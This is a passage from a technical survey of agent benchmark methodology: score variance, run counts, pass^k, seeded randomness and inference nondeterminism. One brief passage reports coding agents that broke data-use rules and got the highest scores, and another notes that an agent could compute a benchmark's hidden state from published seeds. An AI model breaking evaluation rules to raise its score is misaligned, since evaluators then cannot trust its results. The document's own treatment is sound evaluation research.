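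Zou and colleagues call this information self-locking. Training reinforces good questions only if the agent uses the answers well. An agent that uses them badly therefore gets fewer useful answers, which leaves it less opportunity to learn how to use them.

Their remedy is to label individual steps as helpful or unhelpful, for example by whether the patient revealed something new, and to shift credit towards the helpful steps within each episode. On one task, in which the agent infers a user's preferences, this raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 18% under ordinary training to 80%. The exact size of such gains is uncertain, because the model still scored 30% when the researchers flipped half of the labels at random, which leaves them with no information. That 12-point gain may simply reflect differences between training runs.

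The "Unknown" test is useful to benchmark designers however well the remedy works. Like emptying the observations in ALFWorld, it shows how much of a score depends on what the agent finds out.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration with undisclosed rules. It consists of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the agent has to discover both the rules and the goal. Under the rule published at its launch in March 2026, the score for a completed level is

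(h/a)², capped at 1,

where h is a human baseline for the number of actions and a is the number the agent took. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 0.25, and one that takes ten times as many earns 0.01. A very low score can therefore come from completing levels slowly as well as from not completing them. The rule also treats an experiment and a wasted move alike, so it measures exploration and planning together.

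Scores rose from near zero to the maximum within the year. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives the two early results in the table below. The results for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, and the last two come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
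| GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its own notes | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, keeping its reasoning | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, keeping its reasoning | 100% |
| Tufa Labs, winner of the competition for offline systems | 72.56% |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote the rules of each game as compact logical statements and used its own shorthand to track the state and plan.

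Much of the difference between its two scores comes from memory. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. In the other, the software also preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. At the same maximum reasoning effort, the score was 62.7% in the standard set-up and 98.6% in the other. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a threefold gain for GPT-5.6 from the same two changes. A low score in the standard set-up may therefore mean that an agent explored well but lost track of what it had discovered.

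*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an offline system that tests hypotheses about a game's rules with short batches of actions, then records in files which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an open model. Files like these could help an evaluator tell an experiment from a wasted move. If the agent had to write down each hypothesis and its prediction before acting, the evaluator could check whether the next actions could have proved the hypothesis wrong.

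## How much scores vary and how many runs are needed

An agent's score would be somewhat different on other tasks of the same kind, and it might also change in a second run on the same tasks, because chance affects each attempt. Knowing the size of both effects helps a designer decide whether to write more tasks or repeat the existing ones.

### Variation between tasks and within a task

Suppose that each task has a true success rate, the share of attempts that the agent would pass in the long run. The variance of these rates across tasks is σ²_task. The result of a single attempt also varies around its task's rate, and the average of that variance is σ²_within. With n tasks and k runs of each, the variance of the average score is

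Var(mean) = σ²_task/n + σ²_within/(nk).

Adding tasks reduces both terms, while adding runs per task reduces only the second. For pass-or-fail tasks, σ²_task and σ²_within add up to p(1−p), where p is the average success rate. For example, an agent that passes half of its attempts might have σ²_task = 0.15 and σ²_within = 0.10.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Episodes | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
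| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 |

Running the same 100 tasks four times improves the estimate only a little, and no number of runs brings the standard error below 3.9 points. Running 400 different tasks once takes the same number of episodes and halves the standard error compared with a single run of 100 tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* therefore recommends using as many tasks as possible and adding runs only when no tasks are left.

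That advice applies to claims about a whole kind of task. If a developer only wants to know whether a new version of an agent does better on these particular 100 tasks, σ²_task drops out of the formula. Going from one run to four then halves the standard error, from 3.2 points to 1.6.

The variation within a task comes from the environment, the model and the grader. If the three act independently and their effects add up, then

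σ²_within = σ²_environment + σ²_model + σ²_grader.

### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = σ²_task/(σ²_task + σ²_within).

In the example above, the ratio is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. It is 1 if every attempt at a task gives the same result, and 0 if all tasks have the same success rate.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* used this measure on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, calculation and other tools. Two models with web search attempted each question 64 times.

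| GAIA level | GPT-4o, accuracy | GPT-4o, ICC | GPT-5, accuracy | GPT-5, ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (53 questions) | 22.7% | 0.56 | 62.3% | 0.77 |
| 2 (86 questions) | 23.2% | 0.66 | 54.2% | 0.75 |
| 3 (26 questions) | 6.6% | 0.30 | 44.2% | 0.63 |

On the hardest level, about 70% of the variance in GPT-4o's results came from differences between attempts at the same question. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variance that comes from differences between questions. It ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 for eight systems on 50 questions from FRAMES, which require facts from several documents.

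The results also show that repeating the same questions can do little to make an estimate of accuracy on questions in general more precise. GPT-4o made 3,392 attempts at Level 1, yet the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 14.0% to 31.4% because Level 1 has only 53 questions. With 3,392 different questions, the interval would extend only about 1.4 points either way.

The paper recommends 8 to 16 runs for simpler tasks and at least 32 for complex ones, because its ICC estimates stopped changing at about those numbers. These recommendations are for estimating the ICC, and an accurate average score may need fewer runs. The method inflates the ICC when there are few runs. It uses the variance of the task averages as σ²_task, but with k runs per task that variance also includes σ²_within/k of noise. For GPT-4o on Level 3, this error alone would give an ICC of about 0.48 with two runs, 0.35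 with eight and 0.31 with 32. The paper reports 0.43, 0.34 and 0.31. Subtracting σ²_within/k from the variance of the averages would remove most of this inflation, although an estimate from two runs would still be imprecise.

An agent's ICC can be low because its average score varies little between tasks, not only because its results vary between runs. On FRAMES, GPT-5 with search had an ICC of 0.50, against 0.74 for GPT-4o with search, and the paper interprets the lower value as lower stability. The published figures imply that GPT-5's within-task variance was higher, at about 0.09 against 0.06, but also that its variance between questions was half as large, which lowers the ICC by itself. The paper's rule that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC also rises is therefore too strict. For example, an agent that improves from 50% to 90% on every task would fail the rule, because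 its ICC is 0 both before and after.

### How far repeated runs differ

Scores on LiveMCPBench, which tests agents on a large collection of tools, vary unusually widely between runs. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran one agent on the same 95 tasks 23 times. Its score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Both the agent's behaviour and the grading varied between runs. In each run, a language model wrote new criteria for every task, and a second model call judged the agent by them. The experiment does not show how much of the variation in scores came from the agent and how much from the grading.

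The gap between the best and worst run depends partly on the number of runs, so the standard deviation is easier to compare across studies. With a standard deviation of 5.4 points, the best and worst of three runs would differ by about 9 points on average, and the best and worst of 23 runs by about 21.

Even 5.4 points is more than independent tasks would normally produce. The standard deviation would be 4.7 points if all 95 tasks had the same 69% success rate, and 3.3 if half of the variance came from differences in task difficulty. Something such as a slow server may have made many tasks easier or harder together in some runs.

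Scores varied much less across complete reruns of *MM-ToolSandBox*, with standard deviations near 1 point for two agents on 258 tasks. Each rerun used a fresh agent, simulated user and environment, so the standard deviations include variation from all three and from the judge. With only three runs per agent, however, the 95% interval for a standard deviation extends from about half to six times the estimate.

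An agent's total score can stay nearly constant across runs while its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, ran one configuration five times, and its quality index had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Of the 32 combinations of scenario and simulated persona, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents make programs run faster, total scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points across three rounds, while an agent's reward on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average. These changes partly cancel out when a score averages many tasks, and the ranking of the eight agents stayed almost the same.

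How much variance the grader adds depends on the grading method. In *AgentLens*, 60.5% of the variance came from a formal check of whether the agent had completed the task, not from the judges' scores. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which uses a fixed panel of three judge models, rerunning the tested model added 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as judging the same responses again.

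A grader that gives the same verdict every time can still be wrong. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a τ²-Bench task in which the user cancels two reservations and asks for the cost of the remaining flights. The agent correctly answers $708, but the grader requires $1,628, which includes cancelled flights. An agent that gives the right answer fails this task in every run, so the error lowers the score without adding to the variation between runs.

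### Fifty-two identical runs

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, September 2026) reports an experiment with many more repeats. The researchers ran six pairings of an agent program with a language model 52 times each. In each run, the coding agent tried to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The researchers then scored the resulting program on a million flights that the agent had not seen. The score, called AUC, is the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one.

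The average scores of the six pairings spanned 0.0095, less than the standard deviation of 0.0107 between repeated runs of a typical pairing. When the researchers compared two pairings on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker pairing scored higher in 28% to 44% of cases.

Nearly all of this variation came from the agents and the hosted models behind them, not from the environment or the grader. The data and rules were fixed, retraining a finished program changed its score by about 0.0002, and the choice of test flights added an error of about 0.0005.

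The figures exclude the ten runs, out of 312, in which agents broke the rules on using data. Those runs include the seven highest scores, and counting all ten would raise the typical standard deviation to 0.0133. A designer should check for violations before calculating how much an agent's scores vary.

### The environment's share

Much of this variation arises without any designed randomness, and none of these studies separates out how much comes from the environment or from a simulated user. Jain and Sandhu's comparison of seven simulated customers comes closest, but it measures differences between simulators rather than how much one simulator varies from run to run.

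Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, attributes all run-to-run differences on another benchmark, Toolathlon, to the model's sampling. That is an assumption, since Toolathlon's tasks involve many software applications whose responses could also vary.

In an environment with seeds, a designer can measure how much each source contributes to the variance in scores by running the agent several times with each seed. Differences between runs with the same seed come from the model and the grader. To estimate the environment's share, the designer computes the variance of the average scores across seeds and subtracts the noise that remains from averaging only a few runs. A simulated user's share is harder to isolate because its replies depend on what the agent writes, so recorded replies stop making sense once the agent asks a different question.

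The shares from each source do not always add up to the total variance. In the house with a key in one of two rooms, suppose the agent tosses a coin to choose a door. Fixing only the key's position or only the coin toss leaves the agent's chance of success at 50%, so all the variance comes from the combination of the two.

### Succeeding every time

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench to measure whether an agent can repeat its successes, which an average success rate does not show. Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If task i has success rate p_i, average success is the mean of p_i and pass^k is the mean of p_i^k.

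Agents with the same 90% average score can have different values of pass^8. The value is 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task, 0.90 for one that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth, and 0.58 for one that always solves half of the tasks and solves the rest 80% of the time. Raising the average score to the power k gives only the lowest possible value of pass^k.

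The two measures contain the same information about task differences when k is 2, because pass^2 equals the squared average plus σ²_task. As k increases, pass^k depends more on the tasks the agent almost never fails.

If an agent passes c of m attempts at a task, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is C(c,k)/C(m,k), the share of all groups of k attempts that contain only successes. Here C(c,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. For 18 successes in 20 attempts and k = 8, the estimate is 0.35. Raising the observed success rate to the power k gives 0.9⁸ = 0.43, but this method overestimates pass^k on average.

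Toolathlon provides a real example of a mixture of success rates. Lee analysed 22 models with three runs of each task. All three runs succeeded in 12.5% of model-task pairs, all three failed in 65.0%, and some succeeded and some failed in 22.5%. If every pair had the average success rate of about 24%, only 1.3% would have succeeded three times. The mixture includes differences between models as well as between tasks.

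### ThinkingBox

Microsoft's ThinkingBox measures how reliably agents complete 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or handling an insurance claim. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each model 20 times on every task. Every attempt at a task starts from the same records, and a simulated user reveals more facts when the agent asks. For 477 tasks, a program grades the attempt by comparing the final records with the correct ones, and the other 30 also use a language-model judge. The run-to-run variation therefore comes almost entirely from the agent's model and the simulated user.

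The table includes two quantities calculated from the paper's success rates and standard errors. After 20 runs, the squared standard error times 507 equals σ²_task + σ²_within/20, and the two variances sum to p(1−p), so these two equations determine both variances. The pass^20 figure for GPT-5.4 comes from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*.

| Model | Average success | pass^20 | σ²_within | ICC |
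|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.3% | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 0.13 | 0.47 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same average, but the number of tasks solved without a single failure is almost twice as high for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4 passed 128 tasks in all 20 attempts and 45 in none, and it passed the remaining 334 about 61% of the time. A company that wants to hand over certain tasks without supervision can trust Claude Opus 5 with more of them. The difference matters less if a program can check each result and try again.

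In the earlier set of models Microsoft tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 both averaged about 38%. But Kimi-K2.6 solved 84% of tasks at least once and 3% every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 70% at least once and 14% every time.

The 20 runs made the average only slightly more precise. For Claude Opus 5, a single run of all 507 tasks would have had a standard error of about 2.1 points, and 20 runs reduced it to 1.9. The other 19 runs, 9,633 episodes in total, were mainly useful for measuring consistency.

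High values of k also magnify small errors in a test. If a grader wrongly fails 1% of attempts at random, an agent that does everything right has an average score of 99% but a pass^20 of only 82%.

### Bad luck and inconsistency

In ThinkingBox, an agent that always acts correctly could in principle pass every attempt. No agent can count on this when chance can defeat even the best policy. On the standard slippery Frozen Lake, the best policy reaches the goal 82% of the time, so its probability of succeeding on all eight of eight attempts (pass^8) is 0.82⁸, or 20%. A low pass^8 on this map therefore does not show that an agent plays inconsistently.

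A reference policy shows how much of the shortfall is unavoidable. Suppose an agent reaches the goal 70% of the time, which gives a pass^8 of 6%. Of the 94 points it lacks, 80 are due to bad luck that even the best policy would suffer, and the other 14 to the agent's choices. In a benchmark with many tasks, the designer has to calculate the reference policy's pass^k for each task and then average the results, because luck matters more in some tasks than others.

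Those 14 points may still come from a consistent agent. One agent might follow the same mediocre policy in every attempt and succeed 70% of the time. Another might choose at random before each attempt between the best policy, which succeeds 82% of the time, and a poor one, which succeeds 58% of the time. The second agent also averages 70% and has the same pass^8. To tell the two apart, the designer has to compare their actions in the same situations or repeat attempts with the same random events.

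### Detecting a difference of five points

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use a common approximation for the number of runs that each of two agents needs:

runs = 16 × sd²/gap².

Here sd is the standard deviation between runs and gap is the true difference. With this many runs, a test at the usual 5% significance level detects the difference 80% of the time. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed. In the experiment, telling apart two agents that use the same model would take 39 to 113 runs of each agent, depending on the model.

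The next table shows the number of runs the formula gives for a gap of 5 points in success rate, rounded up to complete runs. The standard deviation for ThinkingBox follows from the within-task variance above. The one for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, comes from experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Standard deviation between runs | Runs per agent | Episodes for both agents |
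|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-ToolSandBox (GPT-5.4) | 258 | 1.2 | 1 | 516 |
| ThinkingBox (GPT-5.4) | 507 | 1.4 | 2 | 2,028 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1.5 | 2 | 2,000 |
| LiveMCPBench | 95 | 5.4 | 19 | 3,610 |

The figure for MM-ToolSandBox is the least certain. Three runs are too few to rule out a true standard deviation of 3 points, in which case each agent would need six runs. LiveMCPBench is the smallest benchmark in the table but requires the most episodes. Fixing the grading criteria would probably reduce that number, but measuring the reduction would require regrading the same episodes.

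These counts apply to the existing tasks only. For a claim about other tasks of the same kind, the designer also has to allow for the fact that one agent may be better at some tasks and worse at others. If σ²_diff is the variance of the true difference across tasks, and both agents attempt the same tasks, the number of tasks required is about

n = 8 × (σ²_diff + 2σ²_within/k)/gap².

Suppose that σ²_within is 0.10 for both agents and σ²_diff is 0.05. The gap is again 5 points.

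| Runs per task | Tasks needed | Episodes for both agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 320 | 2,560 |
| 20 | 192 | 7,680 |

With 160 tasks or fewer, no number of runs is enough. If the two agents attempted different sets of tasks, each would need about 1,600 tasks at a success rate near 50%, so giving both agents the same tasks halves the number of attempts needed.

Even a single task can require many runs when it is random by design. On the slippery lake, distinguishing the best policy from one that succeeds 77% of the time takes about 1,040 episodes of each. If the ice were not slippery, two deterministic agents would need only one episode each. Giving both agents the same random slips can reduce the number of episodes needed on the slippery lake.

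## Keeping random environments repeatable

To give two agents the same random slips, designers must control the environment's chance events. They usually start with a seed, a number that initializes a random generator and fixes the sequence it produces. How much a seed helps depends on what they want to repeat.

| What is repeated | What it requires | What a seed contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The exact run | The same random events, model outputs and grades | The random events, if the program assigns them properly |
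| The distribution of episodes | The same program, settings and rule for choosing seeds | Nothing, since new seeds serve as well |
| The conclusion | Enough episodes, preferably new ones | Nothing directly, though shared seeds can make a comparison more precise |

Suppose agent A beats agent B by 10 percentage points over 50 seeds. Repeating those exact episodes helps find bugs and confirm that the published program produced the published score, but it adds no evidence that A is better. If both agents have a true success rate of 50%, one of them will still lead by at least 10 points in over a third of such comparisons. If the agents are deterministic, rerunning the same seeds will reproduce that chance lead every time, so new seeds are needed to check whether A is actually better.

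### Why the same seed can give different luck

A random generator produces numbers in an order fixed by its seed, and each chance event uses the next number. Two agents with the same seed therefore have the same luck only until one takes an action that uses more numbers than the other's.

In the example below, a tool call fails if its random number is below 0.3. Both agents have to cancel an order, but agent B looks up the customer first.

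| Next number | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | Looks up the order: works | Looks up the customer: works |
| 0.12 | Cancels the order: fails | Looks up the order: fails |
| 0.55 | Cancels again: works | Looks up the order again: works |
| 0.88 | – | Cancels the order: works |

The cancellation fails once for A and never for B, although both agents used the same seed. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes the same problem in simulated epidemics. If a vaccine has no effect but the program still draws a random number for each vaccinated person to check whether it worked, every later event gets a different number, and the epidemic takes a different course, as if the vaccine had changed it.

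This removes most of the benefit of sharing seeds and makes comparing two single episodes misleading, but it does not bias an average over many seeds.

The shift does not occur in Frozen Lake, because each move uses exactly one random number. But once two agents are on different squares, the same sideways slip may send one into a hole and leave the other safe.

### Separate streams and event keys

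One remedy is to give each random process its own stream of random numbers. If tool failures and rule changes use separate streams, extra tool calls no longer alter when the rules change. But an extra lookup still changes which number a later cancellation gets, because both draw from the tool stream. A designer can divide the streams further, but Buffalo and colleagues point out that this requires foreseeing every way two runs might differ.

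They recommend calculating each number directly from the seed and a label for the event:

U = g(seed, event label).

The function g always returns the same number for the same inputs. If the label is "cancel order 17, first attempt", agents A and B get the same number for that cancellation, even if they made different calls before it.

The designer has to decide what goes into the label. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) simulates an office in which an agent handles customers' orders with 13 tools. Its label contains the tool, the record and the number of times the agent has made that request. It leaves out free text, so an agent cannot change the random outcome by rewording a request. The attempt number gives each retry a new chance; without it, a request that failed once would fail every time. For events that depend on time, such as a power cut at step 20, the label should contain the step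 instead.

Agents given the same random numbers can still get different results. In Sakib's office, a call may fail because the agent has triggered a rate limit, or return different data because the agent has changed a record. Those differences come from the agents' choices, which a designer wants to compare.

To check whether random draws still depend on their order, the designer can add an event that, like the useless vaccine, draws a number but changes nothing, then rerun the same actions. If anything later in the episode changes, the draws still depend on order. An unchanged episode doesn't prove that all events are properly labelled, because the test may have missed some.

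### STOCKTAKE's event tape

STOCKTAKE, the importer's simulation, goes further and draws every hidden event before the agent acts. Deb and Krishnan generate this event tape as follows:

1. Start one random stream from the seed and set the canal, supplier, demand, freight market, port and product quality to normal.
2. Each week, go through these six factors in a fixed order. If a factor is normal, draw whether trouble starts and of what kind. If it is already in trouble, draw whether it stays at that stage, moves to the next or recovers. Force it to move on once it reaches the maximum time for that stage.
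3. Draw the factor's readings, such as the waiting time at the port, around the typical value for its current condition.
4. After 26 weeks, save all the conditions and readings.

A single random-number stream is enough here because no step uses the agent's actions. Every agent and reference policy gets the same closures, delays and misleading readings.

The tape also lets the designer sort episodes before running any agent. Deb and Krishnan chose 50 seeds from a pool of 200: 12 with short, separate problems, 15 with long port congestion during a rise in demand, and 23 with three or more problems at once. They discarded seeds on which their two reference policies would cost nearly the same. This selection makes the test more informative, but it changes the distribution of episodes. Anyone who repeats the study with 50 arbitrary seeds will get easier episodes on average, so the published method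 has to include the selection rule.

With the tape, an agent's actions cannot influence the hidden events. An agent cannot keep a supplier in business by ordering more from it, or make congestion worse by sending more ships. It can only limit the losses from each event. Such a benchmark therefore cannot test whether an agent learns about hidden causes by changing them.

Event labels offer a compromise that fixes each event's random number but lets its probability depend on what the agent does. Suppose a supplier fails in week 12 if its number is below 0.10, or below 0.05 if the agent has paid its bills on time. With a number of 0.07, the supplier fails only if the agent has paid late. Because outcomes now depend on the agent's actions, the designer cannot list every hidden event or sort the seeds in advance.

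### What paired seeds save

Let A and B be two agents' scores on the same seed, and let a and b be the amounts by which those scores differ from each agent's average. Then

(a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab.

Averaging both sides over all seeds gives

Var(A − B) = Var A + Var B − 2Cov(A,B).

The covariance between two agents' scores is zero when they run on separate seeds, and positive when they share seeds and both tend to do better on the lucky ones. If both variances equal σ² and the correlation is ρ, the variance of the difference between the scores is 2σ²(1 − ρ). For ρ = 0.8, this is 0.4σ² instead of 2σ², so one fifth as many seeds give the same precision, for example 20 instead of 100. For ρ = 0.5, half as many are enough.

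In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) found that using the same random numbers in the simulations being compared reduced the number needed by more than a factor of ten in some studies of disease. The reduction will often be smaller for language-model agents, because the model's sampling adds variation that the environment's seed does not control. If the environment's randomness accounts for half of the variance in each agent's score, the correlation between two agents' scores on the same seeds cannot exceed 0.5, so sharing seeds can at most halve the number of runs needed to compare them.

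Pass-or-fail scores also limit how much it helps to run both policies on the same seeds. The benefit is largest when the weaker policy never succeeds on a seed where the stronger one fails. Even then, distinguishing the two slippery-lake policies, which succeed 82% and 77% of the time, takes about 150 shared seeds, compared with 1,040 episodes per policy without shared seeds.

Pairing seeds can also make a comparison less precise. In the house with the key, suppose one agent always opens door A and another always opens door B. On every seed, one wins and the other loses, so their scores have a correlation of −1, and the difference between the scores has twice the variance it would have with separate seeds. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) finds that pairing reduces variance only when the scores are positively correlated.

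A designer who wants to estimate one agent's average score, rather than compare agents, should use a new seed for each episode. Sakib gives the effective number of independent attempts as G/(1 + (G − 1)λ), where G is the number of attempts that share a seed and λ is the share of variance due to the environment. If λ is 0.5, eight attempts on one seed are equivalent to about 1.8 attempts on separate seeds.

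When two agents are tested on the same seeds, the evaluator has to subtract one agent's score from the other's on each seed and calculate the standard error of those differences. Calculating separate error bars for the two agents loses the precision gained by pairing. *Belief-State Engine* specifies a paired analysis with 300 seeds per environment and three runs of the model on each seed, but its reported main results use 40 seeds and one run, which makes the intervals at least 2.7 times as wide as planned.

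The evidence that pairing helps in training is weaker. Sakib trained a small agent by comparing several attempts at the same task, with tool faults either shared across attempts or separate for each. Sharing the faults raised final success by an average of 5.1 points over three training runs, but did not meet the target for learning speed that Sakib had registered in advance. Sakib also constructs a case where sharing makes the rewards easier to compare but more than doubles the noise in the training signal.

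### Why a model can vary at temperature 0

An environment's seed does not control the language model. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the model's output can vary from run to run even at temperature 0.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store each number with a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

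The order of additions changes because a server processes several users' requests in batches, whose size depends on traffic. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. If a request is processed alone, the processor may split the work between two units and calculate (a + b) + (c + d). In a larger batch, one unit may add all four numbers from left to right. The two results can differ in the last digits. This usually has no effect, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model writes, and all later text can differ.

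Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". In an agent, such a change can alter a tool call, which in turn alters everything the agent sees afterwards.

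Prefix caching, like batch size, can change a model's output for the same request. Each request in an agent's episode repeats the whole conversation so far, and many servers save time by reusing earlier calculations for the repeated part. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this on 80 tool-use episodes, sending one request at a time so that batch size could not vary. Repeated runs without the cache matched in every token in all ten configurations. Turning the cache on changed Qwen2.5-7B's episode in 37.4% of cases, and in 82.5% when the model ran in a compressed four-bit format.

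The cached runs were repeatable once the researchers restored the cache to the same state before each request. This took some care because one server's command for erasing the cache reported success without erasing anything.

Evaluators who run their own model have several remedies.

| Remedy | How it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant calculation | The processor adds numbers in the same order at every batch size | Up to 74% fewer tokens per second |
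| Fixed batch shapes (CoRun) | The server reads each prompt alone and fills up every later batch to a constant size | Some slowdown, but 15–324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant calculation |
| Prefix cache off or reset | Every run starts from the same state | Repeated calculation for long conversations |

When Thinking Machines Lab used batch-invariant calculation, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, this method took 42 seconds instead of 26. The slowdown can also affect other users of a shared server. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, the speed of the whole batch fell by 56%.

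CoRun guarantees identical output only on the same hardware and software, with the same number format and the same division of the model among processors. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that a small reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% depending on the type and number of processors and the batch size.

Users of a hosted model can't apply these remedies themselves, but measuring the variation across repeated runs is a sensible substitute. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) fixed the seeds of the program and the environment and passed a seed to the model's provider, but some variation remained. It therefore averaged the three episodes of each run and calculated the uncertainty from ten runs with different seeds.

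Exact repetition also makes pass^k uninformative. If the agent, environment and grader are all deterministic, every attempt at a task gives the same result, so pass^k equals the average success rate for every k. To learn how reliable the agent is, the designer has to vary the seeds or the wording of the task.

### Frozen, recorded and simulated services

An agent's environment can change between runs even when the model is perfectly repeatable. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, note that setting a random seed cannot keep a web page or a database row unchanged, or prevent a service from timing out. They recommend snapshots, simulated services or recorded tool outputs.

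A snapshot is a saved copy of a database or website that the evaluator restores before each episode. If the evaluator can also run the software behind it, the environment can respond to requests that nobody anticipated. But the saved data goes out of date, so an agent that knows today's prices may give answers that conflict with it.

A recording stores only the replies to requests that earlier agents made. If each request has a 95% chance of being in the recording, an episode with 20 different requests has only a 36% chance of being fully covered. When a request is missing, the program has to return an error or invent a reply, which penalises an agent for taking a new approach. Recordings work best for tools with few possible requests.

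A simulated service can respond to any action its designer has allowed for, and it can use event labels for its random failures, but it can't reproduce conditions the designer left out. Hugging Face's *Gaia2 and ARE* (2025) criticizes existing test environments because their pages never fail to load and nothing unexpected happens. Li and colleagues add that hand-built simulations are expensive and cover too few situations. Adding seeded failures, as Bench2Robust does, fills some of these gaps, but only with the kinds of failure its designers chose to include.

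Simulated users are harder to preserve because their replies depend on what the agent says. An evaluator can run the simulated user on an open model and save a copy of the model, which keeps the same distribution of replies available after a provider withdraws its own models. If inference is also repeatable, the same conversation will produce the same replies. Nobody can rerun a hosted agent after its provider withdraws it, but others can regrade its old episodes from complete transcripts.

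### Published, private and fresh seeds

Published seeds let others rerun the same episodes, check the hidden facts and see whether the designer selected convenient cases. They also let a developer generate those episodes and train an agent on them. Deb and Krishnan write that their episodes cannot occur in training data because a program generates them from seeds, but this holds only for models trained before the seeds became public. An agent that can run code and has both the program and the seed can calculate the hidden state during the test.

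Private seeds prevent this, but outsiders then have to trust the organiser. Repeated testing also leaks information, because a developer can keep whichever changes raise the private score.

Using new seeds for each round of testing is the best protection against tuning agents to particular seeds. All agents in a round should get the same seeds so that the comparison stays paired. Scores from different rounds will differ partly by luck, which the organiser can help account for by rerunning an old agent as a reference.

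An organiser can keep seeds private during a test and let others check them afterwards. Before the test, the organiser publishes a cryptographic hash of the seed list, which is a short fingerprint that can't be turned back into the list. After the test, the organiser releases the list, and others recalculate the hash to confirm that it matches. The list should include a long random string, because outsiders could otherwise guess small seeds by trying them all. Once released, the seeds are no longer suitable for new tests.

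Running an agent on both published and fresh seeds can reveal tuning to the published ones, but only with enough episodes. At a success rate near 50%, the difference in success rate between two sets of 50 episodes has a standard error of 10 points. Tuning would have to raise the published-seed score by about 20 points for this test to reliably suggest it.

### The case for deterministic environments

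Some researchers want less randomness in the systems that agents use. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, argue that today's websites and software services suit people, who tolerate shuffled search results, personalised prices and slow replies. An agent that has to complete a long chain of steps is less forgiving. They call an environment deterministic if it

- gives consistent answers to the same query within a stated period,
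- ranks results by relevance without random reshuffling,
- lets the agent check each answer against an independent record, and
- replies within a stated time.

Ding and Wang's main quantity, δ, is the probability that the environment responds correctly at one step. If steps are independent, a chain of k steps succeeds with probability at most δ^k. For a purchase with six steps, this limit is 53% at δ = 0.9 and 26% at δ = 0.8. They conclude that the gains from making environments more dependable are exponential, while the gains from making models more robust are at best linear.

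That contrast does not follow from the formula. If the agent handles each step correctly with probability q, the chain succeeds with probability (qδ)^k, so raising q from 0.9 to 0.95 helps as much as raising δ by the same proportion.

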